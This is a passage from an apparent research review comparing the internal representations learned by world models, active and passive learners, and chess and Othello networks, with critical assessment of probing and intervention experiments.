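He et al. then tested how well the model supports planning. MuZero's search normally favours actions that its learned policy recommends. When they removed this guidance and replaced the learned value network with random play inside the model, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. The learned policy seems to help partly by keeping the search to familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. In the corridor, it would steer the planner away from the false prediction about moving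 left.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that reconstructs observations from the hidden states, to see what those states contain. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for a few predicted steps but blurry by step 20. Even so, predictions starting from the first move broadly followed the real game. In three Atari games, errors grew faster, especially for small moving objects, and predictions were reliable only up to about the five steps used in training.

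The decoder sometimes left out the ball in Breakout even when it started from a real observation. This does not show that the hidden state lacks the ball, because the ball covers so few pixels that a decoder trained on pixel error is barely penalized for omitting it. The agent could also hardly have played as well as it did without tracking the ball. The decoder affected the hidden states during training, so they may differ from those of standard MuZero.

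Learning to reconstruct observations had little effect on how well the agents played. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues had found the same in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), although the reconstruction objective made the model more accurate. MuZero can therefore act well with a model that leaves out much of what a model would need to keep to predict observations.

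### IRIS and DIAMOND

IRIS compresses each game image into 16 tokens, and a transformer predicts the next tokens from earlier tokens and actions. DIAMOND generates the next image by diffusion, starting from noise and gradually removing it. Both systems train their agent inside the learned model.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied probes to both models on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong. The true positions and scores came from the games' memory. The table gives the R² of linear probes in Breakout, using the best layer of each model. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

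| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The results for the paddle and the score are weak evidence about what the models represent, because a linear probe can read both from the raw pixels. The results for the ball are more informative, since only the trained models gave positive probe scores. But the baseline probes scored far below zero, which suggests that they overfitted their training frames, and a better-regularised probe might close part of the gap. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the probes recovered the ball's position almost perfectly from both models (scores of 0.95 or higher).

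In IRIS, the ball's position may be readable because the model compresses single images, not because it learns to predict the next frame. The image compressor alone gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that predicts the future raised it by only 0.02. The transformer may mainly add information about the ball's speed and direction, which are essential for predicting its path, but the probes covered only positions and scores.

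Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses this information. In Breakout, he shifted the hidden state at one layer along the direction the probe found for the ball or the paddle, and measured how much the predicted tokens changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96. For shifts of the same size, the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of the ball directions.

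This is weak evidence that the model uses the direction as a position, because pushing a hidden state further in almost any direction would probably change the output more, and the experiment didn't compare this direction with random ones. It also measured only the size of the change. A stronger test would shift the ball's coded position to the right and check whether the ball appears further right in the next predicted image.

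### Accurate predictions and successful control

A model that encodes positions accurately may still fail to predict motion. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, encoding a state and then predicting the next one must give the same result as letting the environment move on and encoding the new state. Second, different states must have different representations. To test the first condition, they ran each model forward on recorded actions and compared its predictions with the encodings of the real observations, again using R².

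DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct images and predict reward. TD-MPC2 learns to predict its next hidden state, reward and value, without reconstructing images. LeWM learns only to predict its next hidden state, without any reward. In a CartPole task where the agent must swing the pole upright, the scores after ten steps from image input were 0.97 for LeWM, 0.64 for DreamerV3 and 0.30 for TD-MPC2.

TD-MPC2 nevertheless solved the task, while LeWM earned a reward of only 151 from images, compared with 757 from the exact physical state. The reward-free model predicted its own future states best but controlled the pole worst. One likely reason is that LeWM relies entirely on planning with its model, whereas TD-MPC2 also has a learned policy and value function that can compensate for bad predictions. The swing-up also takes longer than the 30-step prediction test, so even LeWM's small errors may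 have been too large for planning.

Across the study's three control tasks, probes recovered positions well from all the models but velocities less well, particularly from models trained on images. A single image does not show velocity, so a model has to infer it from several. Supplying the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's ten-step score from 0.30 to 0.81 but barely changed its reward, and it did not help DreamerV3.

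### DINO-WM and convergence between world models

DINO-WM separates vision from dynamics. A frozen, pretrained vision encoder computes features for each image patch. A six-layer transformer learns to predict the next image's features from the features of recent images and the actions. To choose actions, a planner tries out action sequences in the model and looks for one whose predicted outcome has features close to those of a goal image.

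In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues used this design to test whether learning the same dynamics makes different models converge. They kept the predictor's design fixed and varied the encoder, using three transformers and a convolutional network, ResNet. Of the transformers, DINOv2 learned from images alone, SigLIP learned to match images with captions, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. The table shows how well each model could plan in five simulated environments, with DINOv2 represented by its smallest version.

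| Encoder | PointMaze, success | Wall, success | PushT, success | Rope, error | Granular, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (small) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 0.50 |
| SigLIP | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| MAE | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.27 | 0.30 |
| ResNet | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.73 | 0.85 |

PointMaze and Wall are navigation tasks, PushT involves pushing a T-shaped block, and the other two tasks involve a rope and loose particles. The researchers used the small DINOv2 model after ten rounds of training as a reference because it planned well across the tasks. At several points in training, they measured how much each model's nearest neighbours in the predictor's layers overlapped with the reference's.

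Overlap was high from the start for predictors built on larger DINOv2 encoders. It rose during training for those built on SigLIP and MAE in most environments, but remained low for those built on ResNet. The broad pattern was the same with SigLIP or MAE as the reference.

This could reflect similarities between the frozen encoders. Li and colleagues therefore measured the overlap between the encoders' features, and between the predictors' features after one and ten rounds of training. If the predictors only passed on the encoders' arrangement, the overlap should be about the same in all three cases. Instead, it was usually lower between the predictors after one round than between the encoders, and then often rose with further training.

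The later rise in agreement between models could still mean that each predictor was returning to its encoder's arrangement. To check this, the researchers compared each predictor with its own encoder. This overlap did not generally increase, and in Rope and Granular it often fell while agreement between models rose. At least some of the agreement therefore arose during training on the dynamics. But agreement that falls and then recovers may end up no higher than it was between the encoders. The experiment shows that the predictors develop new agreement, but not that learning dynamics makes the models more alike overall.

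Li and colleagues attribute ResNet's failure to converge to its architecture. ResNet also plans worse than every other model on four of the five tasks, so this failure might reflect a poor model of the environment. In PointMaze, where ResNet plans about as well as the larger DINOv2 models, a two-dimensional plot of its states moves towards the transformers' pattern. However, models that plan better do not always overlap more with the reference. The larger DINOv2 models overlap most but succeed in only 72% to 74% of PointMaze runs, compared with 100% for SigLIP. Testing a convolutional encoder that plans as well as the transformers would help to separate the two explanations.

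Longer training did not steadily increase convergence. When the researchers extended training to about 50 rounds, individual scores rose, fell or levelled off, while the ranking of the encoders stayed broadly the same.

The researchers also tested whether one model can use another's representation. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small connecting networks. In PointMaze, all six ordered pairs of DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE succeeded in 72% to 90% of runs. In Wall, DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded in 62% and 64% of runs in the two possible orders. Pairs ending in MAE succeeded in 42% and 50%, but those beginning with MAE succeeded in only 2% and 0%. The researchers left out ResNet because its features do not fit the patch-based design.

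MAE's early layers must contain the information needed for planning in Wall in some form, although Li and colleagues suggest they lack it. When MAE's own later layers use the output of those early layers, planning succeeds in more than half of runs. The more likely problem is that the connecting network cannot translate the information. The successful combinations also need to be compared with a baseline, such as untrained early layers, to show how much the connecting networks learned by themselves.

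Every model in this study learns by prediction and chooses actions by searching for ones that lead to a goal image. None is trained on reward, so the results concern convergence among predictive models that take actions as input. Adding MuZero or TD-MPC2, trained on the same images and actions, would show whether predicting reward leads to the same arrangement.

### Giving agents a pretrained encoder

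If an agent needed roughly the same representation as a predictive vision model, a pretrained encoder should help it learn faster. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) tested this on ten control tasks in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced most of the image encoder in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 with a frozen pretrained one, such as DINOv2 or CLIP, followed by a single trainable linear layer.

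Agents that learned their encoder from scratch usually needed no more data than agents with pretrained encoders, and often needed less. They also did at least as well in most tests with unfamiliar colours, sizes and objects. Encoders pretrained on images from the same tasks gave no advantage either, so differences between the pretraining images and the task images cannot alone explain the result.

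The researchers then looked for the cause in a task where the agent swings up a pendulum. Models with pretrained encoders predicted the dynamics about as well as models trained from scratch, but generally predicted reward less well. Across encoders, task performance correlated much more strongly with errors in predicting reward (−0.66) than with errors in predicting the dynamics (−0.22, not statistically significant). In two-dimensional plots, the models trained from scratch separated high-reward from low-reward states more clearly. This suggests that pretrained encoders and encoders trained from scratch organise states differently, as in MuZero's value-warped version of MountainCar.

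Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replied that the changes in these tests had been too mild, because the agents had already seen other colours and sizes in training. Jones and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on kinds of change absent from training, including a new table texture for a robot arm and bad weather for a self-driving car.

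Pretrained encoders again did not speed up learning. Agents that used them did worse than agents trained from scratch under mild changes, but better under severe ones. With the new table texture, the agent trained from scratch did worse than one acting at random, while an agent with a partly retrained DINOv2 encoder lost 28% of its performance. In the harshest driving conditions, the agent trained from scratch lost 87% and the one with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 33%.

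Jones and colleagues also fully retrained some of the pretrained encoders as part of the agent. These encoders lost much of their ability to distinguish everyday objects in photographs, and the agents that used them failed under the most severe changes. The agent's training removed information that a predictive model had kept, which is evidence of impoverishment. Reward may not be the cause, though, because DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct images. Training on the narrow range of images in one task could have had the same effect.

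Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find an object in a simulated house. The researchers then changed the wall and floor materials, lighting, sky, clutter and the look of the objects, but kept the task, floor plan and object positions the same. The table gives success rates before and after all the changes.

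| Agent | Training house | Changed house |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, own encoder | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| TD-MPC2, own encoder | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

DINOv2 helped both kinds of agent, but MAE did not help PPO, so predictive pretraining is not enough by itself. The PPO agent with its own encoder also learned to recognise one particular object rather than a type of object. When the researchers replaced only the target, for example with a different bed, the agent's success rate fell from 94% to 58%. Agents with frozen encoders or world models still succeeded at least 82% of the time.

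Srivastava and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why DINOv2 helped here but not in Schneider, Krug and colleagues' experiments. The earlier agents had seen similar variation in training, their simulated scenes looked less like real rooms, and the pretrained features reached the agent through only one linear layer.

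## Learning from one's own actions or from another's recordings

An agent's representations could differ from a predictive model's because the agent controls its own training data, rather than because the two have different objectives. Psychologists faced a similar problem when they asked whether animals have to move themselves to learn to see. They used a yoked design, in which two learners have the same experience but only one controls it.

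### The kitten carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised kittens in the dark and placed them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten walked, and a mechanical linkage carried the other along so that both had equivalent views. Held and Hein tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow drop on one side and what looks like a deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides, but the carried kittens showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-generated movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

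*Rediscovering Richard Held*, a review of this research, describes a follow-up in which Hein and colleagues had each kitten use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The same kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other. This makes it unlikely that the passengers in the earlier experiment had simply become reluctant to move in response to what they saw.

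It is less clear what the passengers lacked. In 1988, Walk and colleagues repeated the experiment but gave some passengers toy cars to watch and let others drive their own cart by lifting their heads. These kittens passed the cliff test without having walked, so Walk and colleagues concluded that attention matters more than locomotion. In *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out that even these kittens were not fully passive, since they could move their heads and eyes. They also discuss the more basic objection that the passengers may have seen what the walkers saw but not learned which movements to make in response. In that case, the passengers' representations were intact and they lacked only the policy.

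Brain recordings give more direct evidence about representation. In a virtual-reality version with mice, one mouse's walking controlled the display for both itself and a passive partner. The visual cortex of mice normally responds distinctly when what they see does not match their movement. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* reports that this response is absent in mice raised without the normal coupling between movement and vision, and appears only after they first experience that coupling. However, Froese and Ortiz-Garin note that the passive mice could move their legs differently from the active ones. The passive mice's movements were therefore irregularly related to what they saw, which could explain the missing response as well as their lack of control could.

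Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to remove this confound with 35 pairs of people. Each pair held two vibrating distance sensors fixed to one bar, so both partners felt the same movements and vibrations, but only one moved the bar. They had to judge which of two objects was wider, and there was no evidence that the active partners did better. Several participants said they had solved the task without perceiving space, so the result may not apply to perception in general. The experiment also tested adults in a short session, not the development of vision.

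### One stream of data, two networks

In machines, researchers can match the two learners' experience exactly. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paired two networks in what they call tandem reinforcement learning. Both use Double DQN, a value-based algorithm, and have the same architecture but different random starting weights. The active network plays an Atari game and stores its experience. Both networks then learn from identical batches of this experience, in the same order. The passive network plays only when the experimenters test it.

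Unlike the carried kitten, the passive network receives the other learner's actions along with the images and rewards, so it has all the data it needs to connect actions with their results. It still generally performed far worse than the active network across 57 games.

The corridor robot from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose the active robot has learned to go right but takes a random action once in 100 steps. From the second square, it will go left about once in 200 decisions. Going right from there is worth 0.9 and going left is worth 0.73. If the active network wrongly estimates "left" at 1.0, the robot goes left, gets less reward than expected and corrects the estimate. A passive network that makes the same mistake still receives only one example of "left" in 200, because its estimates don't affect the data it is given.

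As this example would suggest, the two networks' estimates were similar for the actions that the active network ranked highest but less correlated for the others. After 100 million steps, the networks ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average.

### Why the passive network fails

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was bootstrapping, which means learning an estimate from other estimates. Double DQN moves its estimate for an action towards

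$$r+\gamma\,\bar Q\bigl(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

where $Q$ chooses the next action and $\bar Q$, an older copy of the network, estimates its value. An exaggerated value can therefore spread to earlier states. To prevent this, the researchers calculated the passive network's targets with the active network's $Q$ and $\bar Q$, so that both learned from the same targets as well as the same data. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping makes the problem worse without being its main cause.

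Data coverage mattered more. The passive network did better relative to the active one when the active network took random actions more often. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, adds few new actions to the data and made no substantial difference. Storing more of the active network's past experience helped somewhat but mostly delayed the failure.

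The researchers also let the passive network play and mixed its own experience into its training data. The gap shrank substantially when that experience made up 10% to 20% of the data, and disappeared at 50%. From a modest amount of its own experience, a network can learn where its mistakes lead, which another player's recordings may never show.

The third possible cause was function approximation, the use of a network instead of a table with a separate entry for every state and action. When a network adjusts its estimates for common actions, its estimates for rare ones change too. In a stricter version of the experiment, the researchers trained one agent normally, copied it, and froze the original's policy. The copy then continued to learn from the original's play. Although this data came from the same policy the copy started with, the copy's performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest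 games.

The collapse also occurred with SARSA, the on-policy method used in the labyrinth comparison, and with supervised learning, in which the copy learned to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. The supervised network's predictions became accurate on the recorded data even as its play collapsed. A freshly initialised network also learned to predict the rewards but never played better than chance, so an overspecialised starting representation does not explain the failure. Too little training does not explain it either, because extra updates on the same data made the passive network worse.

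These controls suggest that poor coverage and generalisation errors both contribute to the gap. In another test, the passive network learned to match the active network's estimates for every action, including those not taken. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games, as one would expect if the passive network had lacked information about untried actions. The effect of network size is less clear, because the paper's main text reports a smaller gap for wider networks and a larger one for deeper networks, but its appendix describes the opposite.

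### Consequences for representations

A predictive model can do well on its test data without being able to predict what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A policy's errors lead it into new situations, where it may make further errors. The poor scores of passive networks therefore do not show that their representations are poor.

In a control that concerns representations, Ostrovski and colleagues had the active and passive networks share their first layers, which only the active network's training could change. The more layers the networks shared, the better the passive network did. When it trained only the last of its five layers, it matched the active network. A representation learned through acting can thus support a good policy even if the final layer learns passively.

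The passive network's own layers may still contain everything the policy needs. In the version with a copied agent, performance collapsed almost as badly when the early layers were frozen, unless every layer except the last was frozen. The frozen layers still computed the representation that had supported good play, so a network can fail even when it contains a good representation. The supervised networks must also have represented enough of the game to predict the rewards of recorded actions.

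A direct test would be to freeze the passive network's early layers and train a new final layer on experience that the network gathers itself. If it then played well, its earlier poor play would have come from how it used its representation. Probes and CKA could compare the active and passive networks on the same images, with pairs of active networks as the baseline. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest using the tandem design to compare the representations that different algorithms learn from identical data.

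*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) extends the design to agents with world models. It adds a learner that, from the start of training, can sample from the active agent's complete record, including its best late runs. Comparing this learner with a tandem learner can show whether the order of the data matters.

Who collects the data can also matter for robots. *RECALL* (2026) compares active with passive data collection for vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models trained further to output robot actions. With one normalisation, a model succeeded in 362 of 500 trials after active collection and 301 after passive collection, while the baseline succeeded in 299. With another normalisation, the two methods performed almost equally, with 308 and 303 successes. The benefit of active collection therefore depended on the choice of normalisation, which is unrelated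 to who collected the data.

### Acting to find difficult images

In tandem learning, an agent learns from a reward objective but does not control which data it learns from. In *Curious Representation Learning for Embodied Intelligence*, Du, Gan and Isola (2021) instead used a self-supervised objective and let an agent gather the training images.

Their system has two networks. An encoder learns by contrastive learning, in which it receives two altered versions of each image, for example with different cropping and colours. It has to give the two versions similar representations and keep them apart from those of other images. An explorer moves through simulated houses and earns reward when the encoder does badly. If $M_\phi$ is the encoder, $\pi_\theta$ the explorer's policy and $\mathcal L$ the encoder's error on an image *x*, the two play a minimax game:

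$$\max_\theta\min_\phi\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathcal L(M_\phi,x)\right]$$

The explorer looks for images that the encoder finds difficult, and the encoder learns to handle them, which sends the explorer elsewhere.

The explorer was at first rewarded for the encoder's error, so it could get a high reward by standing still. If all the images show the same wall, the encoder cannot tell versions of one image from versions of another, and its error stays high. Du and colleagues therefore based the reward only on how differently the encoder represents two versions of the same image, calculated as 1 minus the similarity of the two representations. If the similarity is 0.95 for a familiar wall and 0.6 for a cluttered kitchen, the explorer gets a reward of 0.05 for the wall and 0.4 for the kitchen.

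After 10 million steps, the researchers froze the encoder and trained new agents to use it in two navigation tasks: reaching the place shown in a picture and finding a given type of object. The table gives the agents' path efficiency, measured as it was for the blind agents but with a softer criterion of success.

| Who gathered the images | How the encoder learned | Reach a pictured place | Find an object |
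|---|---|---|---|
| Random explorer | Contrastive | 0.195 | 0.076 |
| Explorer rewarded for visiting new places | Contrastive | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Curious explorer | Contrastive | 0.219 | 0.119 |
| Curious explorer | Contrastive, pairing images from nearby moments | 0.172 | 0.058 |
| Agent trained to reach given coordinates | Reward | 0.187 | 0.094 |
| The new agent itself | Reward, from scratch | 0.173 | 0.037 |

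The first three rows have the same objective and differ only in who chose the data. The curious explorer's images produced the best encoder for both tasks, although in the object task their lead over images from the explorer seeking new places was within the margin of error. The third and fourth rows have the same exploration policy but different objectives, and their results differ more than those of any two of the first three rows. In this experiment, the form of self-supervision mattered at least as much as the choice of images.

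All the agents navigated poorly. Those with the curious encoder found the object in 4.0% of attempts on average, and this average depended heavily on one training run that reached 12%. The other four training runs ranged from 0% to 4%.

Du and colleagues also tested the encoders on real photographs, using a linear classifier to name the type of scene. The classifier was right 21.2% of the time with the contrastive encoder trained with the curious explorer, 9.2% with an untrained network, and 54.6% with an encoder trained on labelled photographs.

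The explorer's policy has its own image encoder, which learned from reward. This encoder had the same basic architecture as the contrastive encoder and received the same stream of images, but it scored only 4.7%. This is close to the comparison this report needs, which tests different objectives on the same experience, and the result favours the view that learning from reward produces poorer representations. However, the explorer's reward shifted constantly as the contrastive encoder improved, so a steadier reward might have produced a better representation.

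The encoder from the agent trained to reach coordinates also did worse than an untrained network on photographs, at 4.3%. But in the navigation tasks, using this encoder worked better than learning from scratch, while freezing an untrained encoder lowered performance considerably. The trained encoder had apparently kept information that helps with moving through a house but not with recognising types of scene.

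There is only weak evidence that curious exploration itself helps with real photographs. In a test where each agent stayed in a single house, the correct scene was among the classifier's top five guesses 11.0% of the time with the curious explorer, 9.5% with the random one and 9.0% with the one seeking new places. All three scored well below the 27.6% that an untrained network had reached in the main test, so their ranking means little.

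Curiosity may help only because a curious agent collects a better set of images. Kotar, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines*, trained contrastive encoders with one architecture on four image collections cut to the same size. Across 20 tasks, most of the best encoders were trained on two curated photograph collections rather than on video frames or indoor scans. No agent chose any of these images, so the content of a collection can make a difference on its own.

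If only the content of the images matters, a second encoder should learn just as much from a recording of what the curious explorer saw. It might learn less if the explorer's choices help mainly by targeting the first encoder's weaknesses. Du and colleagues' experiments did not include a second encoder trained this way. Shilova and colleagues found that exploration improved a predictive model's map of a maze, but their study leaves the same question open.

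### Learning to experiment from recordings

One argument for learning by acting is that observation reveals correlations but not causes. If two quantities rise together, a learner may have to change one of them to find out whether it affects the other. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) agree that an agent must intervene to discover a new causal structure, but argue that it can learn how to do so from recordings of someone else's experiments.

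The simplest task has five variables, A to E, connected by causal links that change in every episode. The agent can set each variable once and observe the others. It then has to make a given variable as large as possible. For example, if setting D to 2 raises E by 3 and setting A to 2 raises E by only 1, the agent should use D to raise E. Trying every variable and then using the one with the strongest effect works for any set of links.

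The researchers trained an agent by behavioural cloning on recordings of an expert who followed this procedure. D never affected E in the training episodes, even indirectly, but in the test episodes it was the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's best action more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

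The agent also learned to choose its experiments. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode, and the expert tested only those. When the cue marked a combination that did not appear in the recordings, the agent still tested only the five marked variables.

Passive learning succeeds here although it failed in the Atari games, probably because the data and training objective differ. The expert deliberately experiments on every relevant variable, the causal links vary widely, and the agent never trains on the same episode twice. Behavioural cloning only requires the agent to reproduce the expert's actions, whereas Double DQN has to estimate the value of actions that the recordings rarely contain. Recordings of an expert who went straight to the goal would not have taught the agent to experiment.

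Explanations can supply some of what recorded actions leave out. In another task, the agent had to pick up an object that was unique in colour, shape or texture, without being told which feature mattered. In one set of recordings, the correct object was unique in all three, so the actions and rewards could not show which one it was. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unique shape, while agents that predicted explanations about colour or texture chose by that feature.

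Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. The model could then experiment and choose correctly when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

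Lampinen and colleagues point out that a language model's training text records interventions as well as observations. In scientific papers and accounts of debugging, for example, people intervene, report what happened and explain why. The results are still experimental data for a model that did not carry out the experiments itself. Lampinen and colleagues nevertheless expect agents and language models to develop more robust causal strategies if they also train on their own actions, as language models do in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

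## Chess and Othello networks trained to win, to imitate or to predict

Board games are useful for comparing training objectives because networks can learn the same game in different ways and researchers always know the true position. A network can learn to win by playing against itself, to imitate human players, or to predict the next move in a written record. These objectives overlap, since a network that predicts the moves in human games is also imitating the players, and the best-known self-play networks learn partly by predicting the moves that a search recommends.

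### Learning the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the position, but finding the colour of a disc requires working through the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from such lists. It received no board, no rules and no reward for winning. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Another learned from about 110,000 championship games, and 5.17% of its predictions were illegal, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games do not explain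 the low error rates, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes had an error rate of 26.2% on an untrained network, 1.7% on the network trained on random games, and 9.4% at best on the one trained on championship games. Linear probes had error rates above 20% on all versions.

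The linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled the discs by colour. In follow-up work, Nanda and colleagues instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, and the linear probes' error fell below 10%, according to the summary in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025). If the network stores +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, a probe for colour would have to reverse the sign on every other move, which a linear probe can't do.

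To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They did not change the list of moves, and checked whether the network now predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They conclude that the represented board can control the predictions.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended the method to chess, using 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The network received each game as text and predicted it one character at a time. A linear probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen then chose a piece that the network was about to move and erased it from the activations. This edit raised the share of the network's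 moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%, but it also blurred the representation of other pawns.

The chess network also represents the players' skill, which helps it predict their moves. A probe separated players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" direction to the activations raised the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the network had predicted weak play because the random opening resembled weak players' moves. Representing an opponent's rating would do little to help a network trained only against itself, so such a network may not represent skill as the predictive one does.

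### Do Othello models agree with one another?

If predicting moves leads networks to represent the board, networks with different architectures might represent it similarly. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. For seven pairs of models, they fitted a linear map from one model's last layer to the other's and measured the cosine similarity of the matched representations. When they fitted the map to examples from the same points in the same games, the similarity was between 69% and 93%.

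Yuan and Søgaard consider this strong evidence that the models learn the board, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The models compared had learned from only 20,000 games, and 24% to 38% of their predictions on random games were still illegal. The comparison also lacks an untrained baseline. For Bart and Mistral, a map fitted without matched examples scored 97%, while one fitted with them scored 79%, so the score depends heavily on the fitting method. All seven models predict sequences, so their agreement is not evidence about networks trained to win.

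### Why the learned boards are fragile

A model can make legal moves in almost every ordinary game without having learned the rules reliably. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and tested each against an adversary that chose the legal moves most likely to lead to an illegal reply.

On ordinary test games, models trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Against the adversary, a model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games. A model trained on 16 million human games did so in just under 40%. That rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves, so its apparent reliability had depended on staying close to familiar positions.

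Training on skilled games also makes illegal moves harder to distinguish from bad ones. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves, and good players only choose three. Training on their games pushes the probability of the other 17 towards zero, along with that of illegal moves, such as moving a bishop like a knight. In random games, all 20 legal moves occur equally often, so only illegal moves have a probability near zero. A model trained on skilled games can still learn the difference from other positions, where the same kind of move is good, but it receives less direct evidence. This may partly explain why Othello-GPT made more errors when trained on championship games than on random ones, although there were also far fewer championship games.

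Balogh and Jelasity tried to remove the ambiguity by training some models on the full set of legal moves in each position. These models were not sound either. Many suddenly became very unreliable once a game exceeded 150 moves, the maximum length in training.

Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the models use the board that a probe recovers. In one test, the adversary chose moves to confuse the probe. When models trained to predict the next move on the three largest datasets made illegal moves in this test, more than 80% of those moves were also illegal on the probe's board, so the information needed to avoid them was present. This result may still be compatible with Karvonen's successful edits, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, and a network may already have used the board to choose its move by then.

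Othello models also have difficulty distinguishing boards that allow the same legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why. If two boards differ only in the colour of one disc, and that colour doesn't affect which moves are legal, the network can predict the next move perfectly without distinguishing the boards, even if the disc becomes important five moves later.

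The researchers divided the training signal for each square into three parts:

- The direct part comes from predicting the immediate next move. It was positive for squares that affect this prediction but indistinguishable from zero for the others.
- The "pre-cached" part comes from later predictions that draw on the current representation. It was positive for squares that do not affect the next move.
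- The shared part arises because the network uses the same weights at every point in the game. What it learns about a square when the square matters carries over to moments when it does not. This part was positive for both kinds of square.

As this would suggest, linear probes recovered the irrelevant squares less accurately than the relevant ones, though still better than chance. The gap grew in deeper layers. Training on prediction can therefore produce selective representations too, as training on reward did when the blind navigation agents built maps that left out their detours.

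### What AlphaZero learns by winning

AlphaZero is DeepMind's program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its network receives the board and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations under the true rules, whereas MuZero searches with a learned model. Training then moves the network's move probabilities **p** towards those chosen by the search, π, and its value estimate towards the game's result:

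$$\mathcal L = -\pi^{\top}\log \mathbf p + \text{value and regularisation terms}$$

So the policy learns by imitating a stronger version of itself. Wins and losses affect it indirectly, by training the value estimates that guide the search.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed this network for concepts that people use in chess, from simple facts, such as whether a player has both bishops, to Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. They used positions from human games and tested every block at many points in training. They also trained probes on the raw input, because some concepts are easy to read from the board. The table shows roughly when different kinds of knowledge appeared during a million training steps.

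| Training steps | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | The balance of pieces began to predict the network's value estimate |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network came to prefer standard openings |
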